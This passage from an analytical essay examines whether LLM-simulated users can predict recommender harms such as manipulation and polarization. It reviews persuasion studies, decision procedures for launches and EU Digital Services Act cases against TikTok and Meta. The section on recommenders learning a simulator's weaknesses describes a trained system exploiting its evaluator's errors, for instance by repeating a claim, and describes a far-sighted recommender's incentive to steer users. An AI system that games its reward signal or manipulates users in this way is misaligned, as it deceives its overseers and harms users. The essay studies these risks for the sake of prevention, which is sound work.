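*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. Playing the person who had posted, the models judged 3,016 replies that had changed the poster's mind and 3,016 that had not. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, but it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors are unavoidable, since a post reveals little about its author. But the models also erred in opposite directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about three-quarters of the failed replies persuasive, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the successful ones.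 The models also gave emotional appeals too little weight, which is a serious problem if a feed influences people mainly through emotion.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person. When given the person's real starting view, five of the six had no clear bias in either direction, but their individual predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The simulated people changed their views more often than the real ones but usually by less. When the models had to make up the starting views too, their predictions failed. A simulation that runs for months has much the same problem, because after the first round every starting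 view comes from the model.

In other experiments, simulated users are too easy to influence. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested messages and chatbots that promoted environmentally friendly behavior. The attitudes of 1,200 real people barely changed, while those of their simulated counterparts changed significantly. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* compares simulated customers with real ones at the same points in conversations with a matchmaking service's sales agent. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of the real replies expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that the customer might lose interest made simulated customers less keen overall, but it didn't make the model much better at predicting which customers would lose interest.

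Because these errors differ in direction and kind, a platform can't correct for them by scaling every simulated effect down by the same factor. The experiments also cover single messages or short conversations, not months of recommendations.

### When the recommender learns the simulator's weaknesses

Errors in simulated users do more damage when a recommender is trained on them, because training selects whatever earns the most reward, including reward given in error. Suppose 100 versions of a recommender are equally good, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the top-scoring version will look 2.5 points better than it is. Adding more simulated users won't reduce this gap if the errors come from the language model.

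*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested a persuader that merely repeats that a claim is true or false. In one conversation about internet censorship, this repetition raised a synthetic user's agreement from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments hardly changed it. Compared with five leading language models, the repeating persuader ranked first or second against ordinary synthetic users, depending on the users' prompt, and last against a simulator that updates its beliefs with explicit probabilities. A recommender trained on the ordinary synthetic users might therefore learn to show the same claim over and over. Moore and colleagues warn against using these users as training targets for this reason.

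*LOGIGEN* (2026) measured a similar problem in AI agents that carry out tasks for simulated customers. Agents trained with a simulator whose replies varied little earned higher rewards in training but became worse at the actual tasks. Agents trained with a more varied simulator had less of this problem. For recommenders, *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that a system trained on a language model's preferences may perform poorly when it first serves real users.

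Researchers are already working toward such training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System*, built a simulator to train recommenders by reinforcement learning, and RecoWorld would reward them for keeping simulated users on the platform. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) suggests training the simulator to behave more like real people before training anything against it. A platform could also test the finished recommender on a different simulator, but a second language model would be a weak check because Chen and colleagues found that models agree with each other much more than with people.

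The simulator's errors can hide manipulation as well as exaggerate it. If synthetic users don't respond to emotional appeals, a recommender trained on them will never learn to use such appeals, and it will look safe until it learns from real people.

### An incentive is not a forecast

Researchers need to know much less about people to show that a recommender has an incentive to manipulate them than to forecast the harm. In the two-step example, steering increases total clicks if it raises the click rate for collapse videos above 40%. Over 100 videos, with equal weight on each, the threshold falls to 30.1%, because there are more later videos to make up for the clicks lost at the start. Even if the change took ten collapse videos instead of one, the threshold would be only 31.1%. So a far-sighted recommender has an incentive to steer as long as steered users eventually click slightly more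 than other users do, and a simulation can show this without getting the size or speed of the change right.

A forecast requires data from real people to answer questions such as whether the click rate on collapse videos would reach 32% or 50%, for how many people, and whether it would fall again once the videos stopped. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have. Part of the difficulty, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, is that outside researchers can rarely get access to the systems, and a company that found manipulation in its own product would have little reason to publish the finding.

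## Using simulation in a launch decision

Nobody has measured how often a simulator correctly predicts polarization, compulsive use or manipulation, so a platform can't use one to certify a ranking change as safe. But a simulation can help the platform decide which changes to redesign and which to test live with extra care.

### From a suspected harm to a decision

Suppose a platform plans to raise the weight of comments in its ranking, as Facebook did in 2018. The team first names the harm it fears and how the change could cause it. Here, publishers might write more divisive posts to attract comments, which would increase hostility between parties. Testing this requires simulating publishers who react to the ranking, in addition to readers.

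Bernardi and colleagues recommend inferring as much of the simulation as possible from real data and stating every other assumption openly. They also want the simulation to run the platform's production code, because a rewritten recommender may behave differently from the one that launches. Zhang and colleagues change only the policy under test in their simulated video app, which makes differences in the outcome easier to attribute to that policy.

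The team chooses its measures and thresholds before running the simulation. For example, it might decide to flag the change if hostile posts' share of the top ten positions rises by more than 2 percentage points (an invented threshold). If the team chose after seeing the results, it could look at twenty measures and report only the reassuring ones.

The next step is to run the old version against itself. The true effect is zero, so any difference is noise. If the share of hostile posts differs by less than 1.5 points in 95 of 100 such runs, a rise of 1 point under the new version could easily be chance. Bonin and colleagues apply a similar check to single judgments. A model that compares a list with itself should rate it a tie, and a model that compares two different lists should favor the same one in either order. These checks can't detect user drift, which arises when the two versions show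 different feeds, so the team also needs negative controls.

The noise also depends on whom the team simulates. Hut and Masoero suggest sampling each group in proportion to its share of the population times the standard deviation of its responses. If 5% of users have responses with ten times the standard deviation of everyone else's, they should make up 34% of the simulated users. After weighting the groups back to their real shares, the team gets the same precision with about a third as many simulated users as proportional sampling would need. This reduces random error but doesn't make the simulated users more realistic.

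The team then replays past launches with known outcomes, including changes that the platform rolled back. It should prefer cases that never became public, since a language model may remember the others. Most harms will have few past cases, so the estimated detection rate will be imprecise. If the simulator flags 14 of 20 harmful changes, the estimate is 70%, with a rough 95% interval of 50% to 90%. The team should also repeat the main comparison with other models, personas and prompts, as in the robustness audits described earlier. If the predicted harm disappears when the personas change from prose to bullet points, the result is inconclusive.

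The platform can then choose among three options:

- Redesign the change if the harm appears consistently and the mechanism is plausible. Repeated redesigns can end up exploiting the simulator's errors, so the final version needs a check on a simulator that the team hasn't used for tuning.
- Run a small, guarded A/B test if the simulation flags the change but the evidence is mixed. Such a test measures the suspected harm directly, for instance with surveys or self-imposed limits, and has a stopping rule.
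- Release the change normally if nothing suggests harm. This still means an ordinary A/B test and a gradual rollout.

A small test can easily miss a rare harm. In the earlier example, detecting a 5% increase in a harm that affects one user in 1,000 took 6.39 million users per arm. A simulation could suggest which users to test. Hut and Masoero propose identifying the personas whose simulated decisions differ between the two versions. If all the harm fell on a tenth of users, its rate among them would be 1%, and a test restricted to that group would need about 634,000 users per arm. If the simulation pointed to the wrong group, though, the test would miss the harm.

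When the change is a safety feature, the people most at risk may be those who don't get it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg made public. TikTok had withheld protections against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case is a strong reason to keep such control groups small and tests short, though it doesn't establish that the protections would have saved him.

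### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed changes are harmful, and that a simulator correctly classifies 70% of the harmful changes and 70% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 | 21% |
| Passed | 30 | 630 | 660 | 4.5% |
| All changes | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A flagged change is about twice as likely to be harmful as the average change, so it deserves extra scrutiny. But a flag isn't enough reason to reject a change automatically, because rejecting every flagged change would discard 270 harmless changes to stop 70 harmful ones. Changes that pass still need the usual tests, since 30 harmful ones get through.

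The 70% is an assumption, not a measured figure for these harms. It is similar to how often simulations correctly predict whether a change will raise or lower clicks. If the simulator caught only half the harmful changes, which is the low end of the interval above, 7.4% of the changes it passed would be harmful. The results also depend on how common harmful changes are. If only 10 in 1,000 changes were harmful, the simulator would flag 304 of the 1,000, and just 7 of those would be harmful.

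A second simulator would help if it made different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, both would flag the same 49 harmful changes and 81 harmless ones, so 38% of the changes flagged by both would be harmful. Two simulators based on similar language models would probably do worse because they share many errors.

Hut and Masoero also suggest combining a simulation with early live results. The odds of harm are

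odds after both = odds before × evidence from the simulation × evidence from the live test

Each piece of evidence is weighted by the probability of the result if the change is harmful, divided by its probability if the change is harmless. For a flag, this ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. Suppose early survey answers are four times as likely under a harmful change as under a harmless one. With prior odds of harm of 1/9, a flagged change then has odds of 1/9 × 2.3 × 4, or about 1.04, which is a 51% chance of harm. For a change that passed, the same answers give only a 16% chance. If the simulator is less accurate than the platform believes, the platform could dismiss a real warning, so an alarming live result should stop the test whatever the simulation predicted.

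### The duty to assess risks before launch

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms in the European Union to assess systemic risks at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 35, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lists testing and adapting recommenders among the possible responses.

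Neither article requires simulated users. It is also unclear when a ranking change counts as a functionality with a critical impact. A reweighting as large as Facebook's in 2018 plausibly would count, while most of the small changes platforms make every week would not.

The clearest use of the pre-launch duty involved an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024, which gave people points for watching videos, liking content and inviting friends. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch, and the Commission, which enforces the Act, was concerned about addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards program two days after the Commission opened proceedings, and later made a binding commitment to withdraw it permanently. Silicon UK's *TikTok Withdraws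 Rewards Programme From EU After DSA Probe* reports that the company didn't admit a breach, so the case never settled how thorough an assessment has to be.

Published assessments may include little about how a platform tested its recommender. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines a 2025 report in which TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm well-being. She finds limited information on how TikTok studied what people see after a first video, such as how often similar ones follow or whether they become more extreme, so outsiders can't tell whether the company used simulated users or test accounts for this.

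TikTok tries to avoid showing series of similar videos on certain themes, but doesn't specify in its report how much repetition it allows. It rates the risk that remains after its safeguards as "medium", based partly on removals of videos that broke its rules. As Isola points out, removals provide no evidence about repetition of videos that follow the rules. A simulation or test account could measure repetition more directly, for example by counting how often a fifth video about sadness follows the first within an hour, with and without the safeguard.

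The European Commission's cases on addictive design remained unresolved in late 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), which the Commission published in February, covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports the demands the Commission made of Meta in July. In November, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to properly assess or reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image.

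TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can respond before the final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to preferences users state explicitly. That would itself be a major ranking change, and the Twitter study described earlier suggests it could strengthen echo chambers.

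Britain's Online Safety Act similarly requires services to carry out a new risk assessment before making a significant change to their design or operation.

### Tests on real feeds

Platforms and outsiders can also test for harm without simulating a whole platform.

| Method | Who can run it | What it measures | Usable before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts on the new version | The platform | What the recommender shows | Yes |
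| Outside audit with automated accounts | Researchers, campaigners, regulators | What the live recommender shows | No |
| Consenting panel with reranked feeds | Researchers or the platform | How people respond | Yes, if researchers can imitate the change |
| Simulation with published ranking code | Anyone with suitable data | How the formula orders posts and how simulated users respond | Only if the platform publishes the change early |

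A single test account can reveal a lot about a recommender. In 2019, a Facebook researcher created an account for Carol Smith, a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina. Within days, Facebook was recommending pages and groups about the QAnon conspiracy theory. The test used the real recommender, so the researcher didn't need to simulate its content or code. But Carol had no beliefs to change, so the test couldn't show how such recommendations affect people. A platform can run the same test on an unreleased version of its recommender. It could also have a language model choose what the account clicks, though the feed would then depend partly on the model's errors.

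Outsiders can create accounts too, but only on versions that have already launched, so their audits can reveal harm only after users have been exposed to it. Dittmer (2026) says in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the Commission's findings closely match two studies by Amnesty International, which documented how TikTok's feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health toward depressive and suicidal content.

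Regulators can go further because they can demand internal documents. Martin reports that the Commission, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, combined TikTok's documents and data with an analysis of about 20,000 videos. An official said the testing didn't require access to the exact algorithm.

Panels are the only method in the table that measures effects on real people. Volunteers install a browser extension that reorders their feed, as in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. Researchers don't need the platform's cooperation, and participants consent to the experiment. But an extension can only rearrange or hide posts that the platform sends to the browser, so it can't imitate a change that finds new posts. Panels are also usually small. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 25, a panel with 1,000 people per arm can reliably detect a shift of about 3.2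 points, but not one of 1 point.

X's published code lets outsiders examine the ranking formula. They can collect posts, estimate the probability of each response with their own model, and compare the order under different settings. Suppose a post from a followed account scores 1.00 and one from a stranger scores 1.20 (invented values). X's default multiplier of 0.75 for strangers' posts reduces the second score to 0.90, so the followed account's post ranks first. With a multiplier of 0.85, the stranger's post scores 1.02 and ranks first instead. Researchers could also show both orders to synthetic users or a panel.

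However, outsiders don't have all the data that X uses to choose posts and predict responses. They also can't confirm that the live system matches the published code, and X may publish a change only after launching it.

### When the launch is already decided

A simulation can make a launch that managers have already approved look as if it had passed a safety review. The people who choose the personas, model and thresholds may also want to launch, and they can keep trying different setups. Suppose five reasonable setups each have a 30% chance of missing a harmful change. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

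Recording the plan before the first run and keeping every result, including those from abandoned setups, makes this harder to hide. Someone outside the launch team could also choose the past launches for the replay and keep their outcomes secret from whoever builds the simulator. The Commission similarly keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. In the EU, platforms must keep the documents behind a risk assessment for three years and hand them over on request, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*.

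Even an honest risk assessment may not change what a platform does. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), from December, concerns scam advertisements, a risk that Meta had identified and that remained largely unchanged over its first four annual assessments. Before simulating a ranking change, a platform should therefore write down which result would make it delay or redesign the launch, because the simulation cannot affect the decision if no result would do so.

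A company's lawyers may prefer not to simulate harms at all, because if a simulation flags one and the platform launches anyway, good records will show that the company had a warning. Avoiding simulation is risky for the largest platforms, since failing to assess a serious risk can itself breach the Digital Services Act.
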